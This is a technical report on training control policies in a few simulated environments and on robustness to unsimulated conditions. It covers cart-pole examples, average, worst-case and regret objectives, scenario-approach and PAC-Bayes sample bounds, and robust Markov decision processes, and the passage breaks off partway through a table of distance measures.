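# Training on a Few Simulated Environments and Robustness to Conditions Never Simulated

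## Observed environments, unobserved conditions and three ways to score a policy

Training in simulation means running a learning algorithm inside a computer model of a task before using the result on the real task. Engineers train walking robots, drones and robot hands this way because simulated trials are cheap, fast and safe. A simulator needs settings, such as the weight of each part, the grip of the ground and the time a signal takes to reach the motor. Engineers can try only so many settings, and the real machine will usually meet conditions that match none of them. They can fit the system closely to the conditions they simulated, or try to make it work across a range of conditions, which lowers performance and takes more data and computation. The same problem arises in prediction, for instance when a hospital adopts a diagnostic model fitted to records from other hospitals.

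### The cart and the pole

The standard small example is a cart that balances a pole. In Gymnasium's *Cart Pole*, a public simulator of the task, a pole stands on a free joint on top of a cart that moves along a frictionless track, and at every step the controller pushes the cart left or right with a fixed force. Suppose an engineer runs such a simulator with poles of length 0.25, 0.50 and 0.75 (in the simulator's units) and changes nothing else.

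Each of the three runs takes place in its own *environment*, a complete set of conditions with every setting fixed. Pole length is an *environment parameter*, a quantity that can differ between environments; the mass of the pole and the strength of the push could be others. The three lengths define the *observed environments*, and the *target set* contains every environment in which the cart has to work, observed or not. Engineers usually start from a *nominal environment*, their single best guess, and define variations around it. *Assessing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Packer, Gao and colleagues, 2018) uses a default length of 0.5, mass of 0.1 and push force of 10 for its cart.

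A *policy* is a rule that maps what the system has observed to its next action. For the cart, it uses four numbers (the cart's position and speed, and the pole's angle and turning speed) to choose a push to the left or right. The *return* is the total reward a policy collects in one run, or episode. Packer and colleagues gave one point for each time step with the pole upright, up to 200 steps. Chance can affect a run, so the measure that matters is the expected return, which is the average over many runs.

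Researchers describe each environment as a *Markov decision process*, which consists of the possible states, the possible actions, the probability that a given action in a given state leads to each next state, a reward for each step, and a distribution of starting states. "Markov" means that the probabilities of the next state depend only on the present state and action, not on anything earlier. A longer pole falls differently, so changing the length changes the transition probabilities and produces a different process with the same states and actions. *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) treats a whole family of such processes as one object, in which a "context" (here, the list of parameter values) stays constant during an episode and may change between episodes. This separates environment parameters, such as pole length, from noise within a single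 environment, such as a push whose strength varies from step to step.

The four numbers that the policy receives do not include the pole's length. A policy without memory therefore has to respond to the same four numbers in the same way whichever pole is on the cart, but the best push for one pole may be wrong for another. So one policy may be unable to match a specialist at every length.

### Four kinds of unobserved condition

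"Unobserved" covers several situations that call for different arguments.

The mildest is *a new draw from the training distribution*. The engineer picks the training pole lengths at random, say uniformly between 0.25 and 0.75, and the cart later gets a pole whose length is picked the same way. Procgen, a collection of video games with randomly generated levels, is an example. According to the survey, the usual protocol is to train on 200 levels and test on the full distribution they came from.

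*An in-range value* lies inside the range used in training, but no shared random process connects it to the training values. After training at 0.25, 0.50 and 0.75, a pole of 0.60 is in range. In-range values are easy to confuse with new draws, but the difference matters. Suppose that, between 0.25 and 0.75, a policy fails only at lengths from 0.60 to 0.61. It fails on 2 per cent of new uniform draws from that range, but it always fails on a cart whose owner has fitted a pole of 0.605.

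*An out-of-range value* lies outside the training range, such as a pole length of 1.00. *Dynamics Generalization via Information Bottleneck in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020) tested values much further out, training on pole lengths from 0.45 to 0.55 and testing at 1.7, 3.4 and 6.8.

Finally, *an unvaried factor* is something that can change in use but was constant in, or absent from, every observed environment. For the cart, track friction is the obvious example, since the simulated track has none and a real one has some. *The Reality Gap in Robotics* (Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues, 2026) lists others that robot simulators commonly leave out, including wear, temperature and the drop in battery voltage under load, which reduces the torque a motor can deliver. Three pole lengths give at least some evidence of how behaviour changes with length, but three frictionless runs give none about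 friction. For that reason, friction belongs here rather than with out-of-range values, even though one could call it a parameter with a training range of zero width.

One environment can combine several of these. For example, a pole of length 0.60 on a sticky track is within the training range for length, but the track's stickiness was not varied in training.

Published work draws these lines slightly differently. Packer and colleagues use "interpolation" for what this report calls a new draw, because training and testing both sample uniformly from the same box of parameter values. Their "extrapolation" score is the geometric mean of three success rates, two of which come from policies trained only in the default environment. The gap they found between the two scores varies widely from task to task. On the cart and pole, the learning algorithm A2C succeeded in 100 per cent of interpolation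 episodes and scored 93.63 on extrapolation. On a one-legged hopping robot, the algorithm PPO scored 39.68 on interpolation and 10.36 on extrapolation. More recent protocols separate the cases from the start. *Dynamics-Aligned Shared Hypernetworks for Contextual RL under Discontinuous Shifts* (2026) uses 20 parameter settings for training, another 20 for in-range tests and another 20 for out-of-range tests, and reports an average return for each set.

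The labels show where a condition lies relative to the training data but do not predict how well a policy will do there. In the experiment with very long poles, a policy trained with a limit on the information passing through its network got close to the maximum reward at all three lengths. The experiment also raised the push force far above its training range, and the two changes may partly offset each other. *Rethinking the Suitability of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms Under Practical Transfer Constraints* (Hamed, Naik and colleagues, 2026) likewise reports a task, spinning an object with a simulated finger, where policies trained on narrow ranges did well in test environments outside those ranges.

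### Average, worst case and regret

Even an engineer who observes every environment has to decide what counts as a good policy. Let $J(\pi, e)$ be the expected return of policy $\pi$ in environment $e$. Three objectives are common.

The *average* objective needs a distribution $p$ over environments and looks for the policy with the highest mean return:

$$\max_{\pi} \; \mathbb{E}_{e \sim p}\,[\,J(\pi, e)\,].$$

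*Domain randomisation* is training with environment parameters drawn afresh from a chosen distribution, typically at the start of each episode, to maximise this average.

The *worst-case* objective needs no probabilities, only an *uncertainty set* $U$, the set of environments against which the method protects. It looks for the policy whose lowest return over that set is highest:

$$\max_{\pi} \; \min_{e \in U} \; J(\pi, e).$$

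*Regret* measures a policy against what was achievable. If $J^*(e)$ is the return of the best policy for environment $e$, the regret of $\pi$ there is $J^*(e) - J(\pi, e)$, and the objective is to make the largest regret as small as possible:

$$\min_{\pi} \; \max_{e \in U} \; [\,J^*(e) - J(\pi, e)\,].$$

All three ways to score a policy are older than machine learning. *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design* (Dennis, Jaques and colleagues, 2020) matches them to classical rules for deciding under ignorance. Uniform averaging corresponds to Laplace's principle of insufficient reason, the worst case to Wald's maximin rule, and regret to Savage's minimax regret.

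An invented example shows how much the scores can differ. Suppose an episode lasts at most 100 steps and earns one point for each step upright. The engineer has three policies to choose from.

| | Length 0.25 | Length 0.50 | Length 0.75 | Average | Worst case | Maximum regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy A | 100 | 95 | 30 | **75** | 30 | 40 |
| Policy B | 70 | 70 | 65 | 68.3 | **65** | 30 |
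| Policy C | 85 | 85 | 50 | 73.3 | 50 | **20** |
| Best possible | 100 | 95 | 70 | | | |

Policy A has the highest average score. It is as good as any policy can be at the two shorter lengths, but it drops the longest pole early. B has the best worst case, because it never scores below 65. C has the smallest maximum regret. Its shortfalls are 15, 10 and 20, whereas A falls 40 points short at the longest pole and B falls 30 short at the shortest. More training data at these three lengths would not settle which policy is best, because the criteria themselves differ.

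Which policy has the best average depends on how the poles are weighted. If the longest pole gets weight $w$ and the other two split the rest evenly, policy A leads until $w$ reaches about 0.38, C leads from there to 0.5, and B leads beyond that. So an engineer who reports only "the best average" leaves out the assumption that decided the result, which is how often each pole will turn up.

The worst case has a different weakness. Suppose we add a pole so awkward that no policy can score more than 5 with it, and all three policies score exactly 5. Their worst cases are now all 5, so the worst case no longer distinguishes them. Each has zero regret on the new pole, so minimising maximum regret still selects C. Dennis and colleagues found a similar problem when they trained an adversary to generate mazes that minimise a policy's reward. Such an adversary is rewarded for building mazes with unreachable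 goals, from which the policy learns nothing. Using regret avoids this problem but requires $J^*(e)$ for every environment in the set. The table gives these values, but in practice someone has to estimate them, usually by training another policy. If that policy falls short of the best, the estimated regret is too low.

Ranking policies by *average* regret, rather than maximum regret, gives the same order as ranking them by average return, because the average of $J^*(e)$ is the same for every policy.

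Regret also gives the loosely used term *sim-to-real gap* a precise meaning. *Understanding Domain Randomization for Sim-to-real Transfer* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2021) defines it as the regret, in the real environment, of a policy trained only in simulation, and *Statistical Guarantees for Offline Domain Randomization* (2025) uses the same definition. Aljalbout and colleagues define two different quantities, the "reality gap", which is the mismatch between simulator and world, and the "performance gap", which is the absolute difference between one policy's returns in the two. A very poor policy can have a small performance gap. Suppose the engineer trained at the two shorter lengths and the real pole is 0.75 long. A policy that returns 10 everywhere has a performance gap of zero and a sim-to-real gap of 60. Policy B, which averages 70 in training and returns 65 on the real pole, has a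 gap of 5 on both measures.

### What the table leaves open

Suppose the cart now receives a fourth pole, of length 0.60, and the engineer must choose which policy to install. Policy A might return 90 or 0 there, since both are compatible with every number in the table, and the same is true of B and C. The length is in range, but that alone does not constrain the returns. Scoring policies by average, worst case or regret does not help, because all three formulas need values of $J(\pi, e)$ that nobody has measured.

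An assumption can supply the missing constraint. Suppose the engineer has reason to believe that changing the length by 0.1 never changes any policy's return by more than 30 points. The table is consistent with this, since the steepest fall is A's drop of 65 points over 0.25, or 26 points per 0.1. Policy A returned 95 at 0.50, so it must return at least 65 at 0.60. C must return at least 55 and B at least 40. A now has the highest guaranteed return at the new length, which makes it the cautious choice, although it had the lowest worst case over the original three lengths. B could still do better than A at 0.60, because the assumption allows it any return from 40 to 100.

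The same assumption is useless for a pole length of 1.00, because the nearest observed length is 0.25 away, the allowed change is 75 points, and no policy has a floor above zero. It does not apply to friction on the track, because it concerns changes of length. Published methods use assumptions of this kind. *Zero-Shot Context Generalization in Reinforcement Learning from Few Training Contexts* (2025), for example, replaces the transition and reward functions with linear approximations around one training environment and uses them to generate data for nearby environments. How far from the training environment this works depends on how close to linear the true functions are.

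There is some evidence that policies rank differently in training and in use. Zhao, Sigaud and colleagues (2019), in *Investigating Generalisation in Continuous Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained seven variants of PPO on five simulated control tasks and compared their training returns with their scores after a shift in parameters such as mass and friction. The correlation was negative on four of the tasks, between −0.42 and −0.63, and 0.32 on the fifth. Each correlation is based on only seven points, so none is convincing alone, but together they make it hard to assume that the variant that does best in training will also do best elsewhere.

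Saengkyongam, Thams and colleagues (2021), in *Invariant Policy Learning*, put the general point in terms of the worst case. They study one-step decisions, such as choosing a drug dose from a patient's measured features, with data from a set of observed environments $\mathcal{E}^{\text{obs}}$ inside a larger set $\mathcal{E}$. The goal is the policy with the best worst-case expected reward over the larger set:

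$$\arg\max_{\pi} \; \inf_{e \in \mathcal{E}} \; \mathbb{E}^{\pi, e}[R].$$

If some environments in $\mathcal{E}$ are unobserved, they state, nobody can solve this maximin problem without further assumptions.

A simplified version of their example shows why. A hidden quantity $U$ is distributed symmetrically around zero. Action 0 gives a reward of $U$ and action 1 gives a reward of $-U$. The system observes only a signal $X = \gamma U$, where $\gamma$ depends on the environment. In the observed environment $\gamma = 1$, so the signal has the same sign as $U$, and the best rule is to take action 0 when $X$ is positive and action 1 when it is negative. This rule always gets a reward of $|U|$ in that environment, but it always gets $-|U|$ in an environment with $\gamma = -1$.

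Two engineers might have identical data, all from the environment with $\gamma = 1$. The first will use the system only in that environment and should follow the signal. The second must also allow for $\gamma = -1$ and should ignore the signal, because a rule that gains average reward by using the signal in one environment loses the same amount in the other, and no rule can guarantee an expected reward above zero. A method that uses only the data will give both engineers the same policy, so it must fail at least one of them, however much data it has.

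Saengkyongam and colleagues avoid this problem by assuming that some observable features keep a stable relation to the reward in every environment. Research on prediction also relies on such assumptions. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) notes that generalising to arbitrary test environments is impossible, so researchers assume some structure in the full set of environments. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (2020) points out that methods differ in the kind of invariance they assume. In their theory of domain randomisation, Chen and colleagues likewise assume that one simulator setting reproduces the real environment exactly.

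Five main assumptions could link the observed environments to a new one. The first is that the new environment is a random draw from the same distribution as the observed ones. The second is that returns vary smoothly with the parameters. The third is that the uncertainty set contains the real environment. The fourth is that a policy's own experience is enough to identify which environment it is in. The fifth is that some relation between observations and outcomes holds in every environment.

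## What a random sample of environments guarantees

If the observed and future environments are drawn independently from the same distribution, the guarantee does not require returns to vary smoothly with pole length. The engineer must be able to sample from the distribution but does not have to be able to describe it.

Suppose the engineer wants the weakest adequate motor for the cart. Each environment, with its own pole, masses and friction, requires some minimum motor strength. The engineer draws N environments at random, works out the minimum for each, and chooses a motor that just meets the highest. That motor fails in a new environment only if the new one requires more strength than all the others did. Before the environments are drawn, each of the N + 1 is equally likely to have the highest requirement, so the chance of failure is at most 1/(N + 1). With 99 sampled environments, that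 is at most 1 per cent.

### The scenario approach

Calafiore and Campi (2006), in *The Scenario Approach to Robust Control Design*, turned this kind of reasoning into a method for designs with many adjustable numbers. The engineer writes the design as a list $\theta$ of $n$ numbers, such as the gains of a controller, and writes the requirement as a function $f(\theta, e)$ that is zero or negative when the design is acceptable in environment $e$. Ideally the design would minimise some cost $c^{\top}\theta$ while meeting the requirement in every environment of the uncertainty set. That set usually has infinitely many members, which often makes the problem intractable. So the engineer draws $N$ environments and solves a smaller problem:

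$$\min_{\theta} \; c^{\top}\theta \quad \text{subject to} \quad f(\theta, e_i) \le 0, \quad i = 1, \dots, N.$$

The function $f$ must be convex in $\theta$, so if two designs are acceptable in an environment, any weighted average of them must be acceptable there too.

The solution works in all $N$ sampled environments. Its *violation probability* is the chance that it fails in a newly drawn one. Campi, Garatti and Prandini (2009), in *The scenario approach for systems and control design*, state that if

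$$N \ge \frac{2}{\varepsilon}\left(\ln\frac{1}{\beta} + n\right),$$

then, with probability at least $1 - \beta$, the violation probability is no more than $\varepsilon$. Here $\varepsilon$ is the share of future environments in which the engineer will tolerate failure. The other number, $\beta$, allows for bad luck in the sampling: the draw might, for instance, produce nearly the same environment $N$ times.

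Take ten design variables, $\varepsilon = 0.05$ and $\beta$ of one in a million. The logarithm $\ln(1/\beta)$ is 13.8, adding 10 gives 23.8, and multiplying by $2/\varepsilon = 40$ gives 953 environments. Lowering $\beta$ to one in a trillion raises the number only to 1,506, whereas lowering $\varepsilon$ to 0.005 raises it to 9,527. Reducing the failure rate therefore requires many more additional environments than increasing confidence does. The formula is somewhat loose. *Randomized Methods for Design of Uncertain Systems* (Alamo, Tempo and colleagues, 2013) replaces the constant 2 by about 1.59 and $n$ by $n - 1$, which reduces the 953 to 722.

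Campi and colleagues work through an example in which a controller must cancel noise in a system with four uncertain coefficients. With three design variables (two gains and the noise level to guarantee), $\varepsilon = 0.01$ and $\beta = 10^{-10}$, the design requires 5,206 samples. The resulting controller keeps the output variance below 1.16 in all but at most 1 per cent of systems. On the nominal system it leaves a variance of about 0.12, while a controller tuned to that system reduces the variance to zero but exceeds 1.16 in some of the others.

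### Why the number of uncertain parameters drops out

The $n$ in the formula counts design variables, and the formula does not include the number of environment parameters. Testing every combination of ten values for each of ten parameters would instead require $10^{10}$ runs. At a hundredth of a second per run, that would take more than three years, compared with about ten seconds for 953 runs.

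The reason is the same as for the motor. Only the most demanding environment determined which motor to buy, so the engineer could have discarded the rest of the sample without changing the choice. *On Repetitive Scenario Design* (Calafiore, 2016) explains that in a convex problem with $n$ design variables, at most $n$ of the sampled environments matter in the sense that removing any one of them would improve the optimum. Suppose we draw $N + 1$ environments and set one aside at random. If the design fitted to the other $N$ fails in the environment set aside, that environment must be one of the at most $n$ that matter among the $N + 1$. The average chance of failure is therefore at most $n/(N + 1)$, however many parameters describe an environment. The sample-size formula strengthens this bound on the average into one that holds with confidence $1 - \beta$.

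An environment can be a whole history of disturbances. In another example from Campi and colleagues, each sample is a 300-step disturbance signal, and 1,042 samples suffice for a three-variable design with $\varepsilon = 0.05$.

If a design fails in just one of the $10^{10}$ combinations, however, the full grid will find the failure and the 953 random draws will almost certainly miss it. This is consistent with the theorem, because the probability of such a failure is far below 5 per cent.

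### Policies that are neural networks

The theorem's convexity requirement excludes most policies that engineers now train in simulation, because blending the weights of two good neural networks does not in general produce a good network. Even if the theorem did cover them, a policy with a million weights would need about 40 million environments at $\varepsilon = 0.05$.

Checking a finished policy is much easier than designing one, and does not require convexity. Alamo and colleagues recall a result showing that 270 fresh environments are enough for $\varepsilon = 0.05$ and $\beta$ of one in a million. This means that a new environment will produce a score below the policy's worst in those 270 with probability at most 5 per cent. For a finite list of candidates, the number of environments needed grows only with the logarithm of the list's length. With a million candidate policies, 553 environments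 are enough for a guarantee covering every candidate that passes in all of them.

*Margin theory for the scenario-based approach to robust optimization in high dimension* (Lauer, 2023) avoids the need for convexity in another way, by having the design meet each sampled requirement with a margin. The resulting bound does not depend explicitly on the number of variables and holds for any design, including one found by an imperfect search. However, it depends on how varied the possible requirement functions are, and in its basic form it shrinks more slowly as the sample grows. One of its terms, $\sqrt{\ln(1/\beta)/(2N)}$, needs 2,764 environments to fall to 0.05 when $\beta$ is one in a million, not counting the contribution from the variety of the functions.

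The bound that robotics researchers have applied to neural networks comes from Majumdar, Farid and Sonar (2020), in *PAC-Bayes Control*. "PAC" stands for "probably approximately correct". Their method learns a probability distribution over policies, and the robot draws its policy from that distribution. If the cost of a run lies between 0 and 1, then with probability at least $1 - \delta$ over the draw of the training environments,

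$$C_{\mathcal{D}}(P) \le C_S(P) + \sqrt{\frac{\mathbb{D}(P\,\|\,P_0) + \ln(2\sqrt{N}/\delta)}{2N}}.$$

The left side is the expected cost in new environments from the distribution $\mathcal{D}$. $P$ is the learned distribution over policies, $C_S(P)$ is its average cost over the $N$ training environments, and $P_0$ is a distribution over policies that the engineer fixed before seeing any of those environments. $\mathbb{D}(P\,\|\,P_0)$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far training moved $P$ from $P_0$. It is zero if the two are the same. If $P_0$ spreads its weight evenly over 50 policies and training settles on one, it is $\ln 50$, or about 3.9. The size of the network does not appear directly, so a large network can get a good bound if training moved the distribution over its weights only a little from $P_0$.

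For a divergence of 20 and $\delta = 0.01$, the added term is 0.37 with 100 environments and 0.12 with 1,000. So with 100 environments, even a policy that never failed in training is guaranteed only a failure rate of at most 37 per cent. Training minimises the whole right-hand side of the bound, which discourages policies that fit the training environments but have a large divergence.

### How many environments experiments have needed

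Majumdar and colleagues first tried this on a simulated wheeled robot that steers among 20 to 40 randomly placed cylinders, with 50 candidate steering rules and $\delta = 0.01$. They estimated the true collision rate from 100,000 further environments. The guaranteed rates come from a tighter version of the bound.

| Training environments | Guaranteed collision rate (at most) | Estimated true collision rate |
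|---|---|---|
| 100 | 17.8% | 8.7% |
| 500 | 13.5% | 8.4% |
| 1,000 | 12.1% | 8.8% |
| 10,000 | 9.6% | 8.3% |

Increasing the sample from 100 to 10,000 environments hardly changes the true rate. With only 50 simple rules to choose from, 100 environments were already enough to find a good one, and the other 9,900 mainly strengthened the guarantee.

A second experiment used a neural network that chooses where a robot arm should grip an object. After training on 2,000 objects, the guaranteed success rate was 70.6 per cent, and the arm picked up 82.0 per cent of 1,000 new ones. The same network trained only to minimise training loss picked up about 78 per cent and came with no guarantee. A small drone with policies trained in 1,000 simulated obstacle courses had a guaranteed success rate of 88.6 per cent and succeeded in 18 of 20 real flights. Eighteen successes in 20 flights are compatible with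 a true rate from about 68 to 99 per cent. The theorem does not cover the real flights, because their courses were not drawn from the simulator.

The older evidence on larger networks comes from video games. In *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues (2018) trained agents on sets of 100 to 16,000 levels of CoinRun, a platform game with randomly generated levels. Agents trained on fewer than about 4,000 levels did much worse on new levels than on their training levels, and some gap remained at 16,000. In some of the later Procgen games, agents needed as many as 10,000 levels to close the gap. These counts come from the networks and algorithms of 2018 and 2019. More levels from the same generator cannot help with anything the generator never changes, such as the coin's position at the end of each CoinRun level.

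Current studies of changed physics often use far fewer environments. The 2026 protocol described earlier, for example, uses sets of 20 parameter settings. With 20 training environments and a divergence of 20, the added term in the PAC-Bayes bound is 0.82 on a scale from 0 to 1, so the bound guarantees almost nothing. Testing on 20 settings is also weak evidence about rare failures. If the settings were drawn at random and a policy passed in all of them, one could rule out only failure rates above 14 per cent, with 95 per cent confidence. These studies can still show which of two methods has the higher average return, which is mostly what their designers want to know.

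### Independent draws from the right distribution

If an engineer builds a thousand simulated environments from ten terrain maps, with a hundred small variations of each, the number of independent environments is closer to ten as far as terrain is concerned. Reusing a test sample also breaks independence. An engineer who adjusts a policy after each failed test and retests it on the same environments gradually fits the policy to them, so Alamo and colleagues require a fresh test sample in every round. Using the same $\beta$ at several stages can overstate confidence, because the chance that at least one stage fails can then exceed $\beta$. Wu, Wagner and colleagues (2025) object to an earlier guarantee for this reason in *PAC One-Step Safety Certification for Black-Box Discrete-Time Stochastic Systems*.

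It can be hard to say which distribution a sample represents. In *Scenario-based Data-Enabled Predictive Control*, Zieglmeier, Recke and Hudoba de Badyn (2026) apply the scenario formula to a controller that plans directly from recorded data. They have no model of the disturbances, so they store the differences between the controller's past predictions and the measured outputs, and draw scenarios at random from that store. On a model of a Boeing 747 and on a system of two water tanks, this greatly reduced constraint violations compared with the standard controller. The draws are independent of one another, but how well they represent future errors depends on whether future conditions resemble those in which the controller collected the stored errors. An adaptive version reduces this problem by adding new errors to the store during operation.

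The formula holds for every distribution, so the engineer need not know the distribution, but the result may not hold if the distribution changes between sampling and use. If no environment is more than four times as common in use as it was in the sampling, a 5 per cent violation probability can grow to at most 20 per cent. Without some such limit, it can grow to 100 per cent.

Majumdar and colleagues assume that the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the training distribution to the one in use is at most some known number, and their bound guarantees performance for every distribution within that limit. In their test, the training obstacles tended to be smaller than the later ones, and the divergence was 0.0819. With 1,000 environments, the bound guaranteed a collision rate of at most 23.8 per cent, compared with 8.9 per cent for the ordinary bound, which assumes the distribution doesn't change.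 With 5,000 environments, the guaranteed maximum was 19.7 per cent, while the estimated true rate was about 8 per cent.

This extension covers changes in how often environments occur, but not new kinds of environment. The divergence is infinite if the new distribution gives positive probability to anything that had probability zero in training, such as pole lengths outside the training range or any friction on the track.

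### When a small violation probability is not enough

Even with the right distribution, the guarantee only limits how often failures occur across the whole population of future environments. It guarantees nothing about a particular environment, such as the one with the 0.605 pole described earlier, and it doesn't limit how severe failures are. If any failure within a known range would be unacceptable, the engineer needs the worst-case objective over the full set.

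The number of samples needed grows quickly as $\varepsilon$ shrinks. Choi, Deo and colleagues (2024), in *Reduced Sample Complexity in Scenario-Based Control System Design via Constraint Scaling*, calculate that guaranteeing a failure rate of at most one in a thousand with 95 per cent confidence takes 7,992 samples for a single design variable. They reduce this to 969 by tightening every requirement by a factor of 1.2 and assuming that the uncertain quantities follow a normal distribution. Unlike the original method, theirs requires knowing how fast the probability of extreme values falls off, and their proof applies in the limit of very small $\varepsilon$. In their experiments, the tightened designs stayed below the target failure rate but had a higher control cost.

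Calafiore's method reduces the sample size without assuming anything about the tails. The engineer draws a smaller sample, tests the resulting design and starts again if it fails. If each attempt has at least a 60 per cent chance of success and the test is exact, the expected number of attempts is at most 1.67, and the chance of needing more than 23 attempts is below one in a billion. In the ten-variable example, each attempt would use about 210 environments instead of 953. Exact tests are rarely available, so the practical version tests the design on further random draws.

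Such tests have to allow for some failures. In an example from Alamo and colleagues, the best possible design fails in about 7.4 per cent of environments, and the engineer would accept up to 10 per cent. A test that requires 100 successes in a row would pass this design only about once in 2,200 tries.

The guarantee also depends on what counts as one draw. The certificates of Wu and colleagues cover a single time step. For all but a small fraction of safe states, the system will probably still be safe one step later. They intend engineers to apply this guarantee again at each step, and they state that it does not make every trajectory safe. If the chance of staying safe were 99 per cent at every step, the chance of staying safe for 200 steps would be about 13 per cent. When each draw is a whole run in an environment, as in PAC-Bayes control, the guarantee already covers whole runs of that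 length.

### Similar environments can still be hard to learn from

All these bounds are stated in terms of the number of environments sampled. None limits the work of finding a policy that does well in the sample, and that work can be very large even when the environments look almost alike.

*When Is Generalizable Reinforcement Learning Tractable?* (Malik, Li and Ravikumar, 2021) studies environments that share their states and actions, last $H$ steps and have total returns between 0 and 1. Learning is easy if the environments' rewards and transition probabilities differ by much less than $1/H$ per step. Suppose a run has 100 steps and only the rewards differ, by at most 0.0001 per step. Any policy's returns in two of the environments differ by at most 0.01, so training in one of them is enough. But if rewards can differ by 0.01 per step, the differences can add up to 1, the whole range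 of possible returns.

At that level of similarity, there are cases in which finding a policy within 0.25 of the best simple (linear) one provably takes a number of trials that grows exponentially, as the smaller of $|\mathcal{A}|^H$ and $2^d$, where $|\mathcal{A}|$ is the number of actions and $d$ the number of features that describe a state and action. This is true even though the learner can sample environments for free and try any action in any state, each environment is easy to solve on its own, and one policy is optimal in all of them from the starting state. The proof uses a branching tree of decisions. Each environment has good routes that are easy to find, but the route that is good in all of them is hidden among the others, and the learner has to try nearly every route to find it. A second version of the result holds when the rewards are identical and the transitions differ slightly.

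Learning becomes efficient, meaning that the required sample grows polynomially, if one policy is close to optimal in every environment from every state, not just from the start. The algorithm then builds the policy one step at a time. At each step it tries every action in a sample of environments, estimates the best return still achievable afterwards, and keeps the action with the highest average. The sample can still be large. For 50 steps, two actions, an error of 0.1 and 99 per cent confidence, the stated size is about 2.5 million environments for each step. The proof also requires all environments to have the same deterministic transitions, so they may differ in their rewards, for example in where a robot has to go, but not in pole length, mass or friction.

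## Training for the worst case in a chosen range

An engineer who cannot accept even rare failures within a known range can train for the worst environment in an uncertainty set. The result depends on which environments the engineer includes in the set.

### The robust Bellman update

A *robust Markov decision process* has the same states, actions and rewards as an ordinary one, but it has a set of transition functions, called the uncertainty set $\mathcal{P}$, instead of just one. Researchers have studied these processes since the mid-2000s, and *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Grand-Clément, 2026) collects the main results.

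Ordinary planning works backwards from the end of the episode. At the last step, the value of a state is the best reward available there. One step earlier, the value of an action is its immediate reward plus the average value of the states it may lead to, and the value of a state is the value of its best action. The robust version takes that average under the least favourable transition in the set. Xu, Panaganti and Kalathil (2023), in *Improved Sample Complexity Bounds for Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning*, give the resulting *robust Bellman equation* for step $h$, which in full is

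$$V_h(s) = \max_{a} \Big\{ r_h(s,a) + \min_{P \in \mathcal{P}_{h,s,a}} \sum_{s'} P(s')\, V_{h+1}(s') \Big\}.$$

Here $\mathcal{P}_{h,s,a}$ contains the allowed probability distributions over the next state $s'$ after action $a$ in state $s$. The minimum selects the worst distribution for each action, and the maximum selects the action with the best worst case.

Suppose the set contains the cart's three pole lengths, and that in some state the two pushes lead to next states with these (invented) values:

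| | Length 0.25 | Length 0.50 | Length 0.75 | Average | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push left | 60 | 55 | 50 | 55 | **50** |
| Push right | 80 | 70 | 20 | **56.7** | 20 |

Both pushes give the same immediate reward. A planner that uses only the nominal length of 0.50 pushes right, as does one that averages over the three lengths, but the robust planner pushes left.

In tasks without a fixed end, the algorithm multiplies a reward by a discount factor $\gamma$, which is below 1, for each step of delay, and repeats the update until the values stop changing. Each update shrinks the gap between any two sets of value estimates to at most $\gamma$ times its previous size. This property, called *contraction*, makes the values converge to the same answer from any starting point. With $\gamma = 0.99$, about 460 updates are enough to reduce an initial error to 1 per cent of its size.

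### Separate choices in every state

The update minimises over one transition at a time. This gives the true worst case only if the set allows every combination of the separate choices. Theorists call such a set *rectangular*, because two quantities that vary independently within their ranges fill a rectangle. In the most common version, *(s,a)-rectangularity*, the worst transition for each pair of state and action can be chosen independently of the others.

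The method needs rectangularity because the backward calculation assigns each possible next state its lowest value separately. Without rectangularity, the transitions that make one state worst may be incompatible with those that make another worst, and the calculation then combines values that no single environment in the set produces. For general sets, finding the best robust policy is strongly NP-hard (a known result restated in *Dual Formulation for Non-Rectangular Lp Robust Markov Decision Processes*, 2025), so no efficient algorithm for all cases is likely to exist. The contraction property also fails without rectangularity.

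Pole length does not vary from one state to the next, so a set of pole lengths is not rectangular. *Dynamic Programming-Compatible Uncertainty Sets in Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2024) gives the same reason in a five-state example, where one unknown parameter affects the transitions out of two states. To use the update anyway, the engineer has to enlarge the set until it contains every combination of pole lengths across states, including carts whose pole changes length mid-run.

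Suppose the cart has to swing its pole up and then balance it. A fast policy loses 10 points in the swing-up if the pole is long and 10 points in the balancing if the pole is short. A real pole's length doesn't change between the two stages, so the fast policy loses 10 points in all. A slower policy loses 15 points with any pole. The rectangular set includes a pole that is long during the swing-up and short during the balancing. The fast policy loses 20 points with that pole, so the robust calculation selects the slower policy, even though the fast one does better with every pole that could exist. *Robust Markov Decision Process* (2018) warns that such sets can be very conservative when the transitions in different states depend on common underlying factors. Mass, friction and delay are such factors.

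The enlarged set still contains all the real poles, so its worst case is a valid lower limit on performance with any of them, though it may be far below their actual worst case.

A weaker condition, *s-rectangularity*, keeps the states independent but lets the transitions of different actions in one state depend on each other. Grand-Clément's notes give an example in which one action leads to a good state with probability $p$ and the other with probability $1-p$. If $p$ is unknown but the same for both actions, choosing between them with a fair coin reaches the good state half the time whatever $p$ is, while always choosing the same action guarantees nothing. Under (s,a)-rectangularity, both actions can be bad at once, so randomizing does not help. The best policy for an s-rectangular set may therefore have to be random, whereas an (s,a)-rectangular set always has a deterministic best policy.

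Other conditions allow some dependence between states. In an *r-rectangular* set, all transitions are fixed mixtures of a few shared factors, and only the factors vary independently. *Dynamic Programming-Compatible Uncertainty Sets* combines shared factors for some states with separate choices for the rest.

### A list, a range or a ball

The simplest uncertainty set is a finite list of simulator settings, such as three pole lengths. The minimum in the update is then the lowest of three numbers.

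A parameter range, such as every pole length from 0.25 to 0.75, is closer to how engineers describe what they know. It contains infinitely many environments, so an algorithm has to search it or sample from it. Checking only the two ends will find the worst case if returns always rise or always fall with length. Otherwise, the worst length may lie in between.

The third approach uses a ball of distributions around the nominal environment. The engineer chooses a distance measure $D$ and a radius $\rho$, and $\mathcal{P}_{h,s,a}$ contains every distribution $P$ within distance $\rho$ of the nominal distribution $P^o$. Xu and colleagues analyse four such measures. The last column below shows each measure applied to an action that keeps the pole up with probability 0.9 in the nominal environment and 0.8 in another.

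| Measure | Definition | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| Total variation | $\frac{1}{2}\sum_{s'} \lvert P(s') - P^o(s') \rvert$ | 0.1 |
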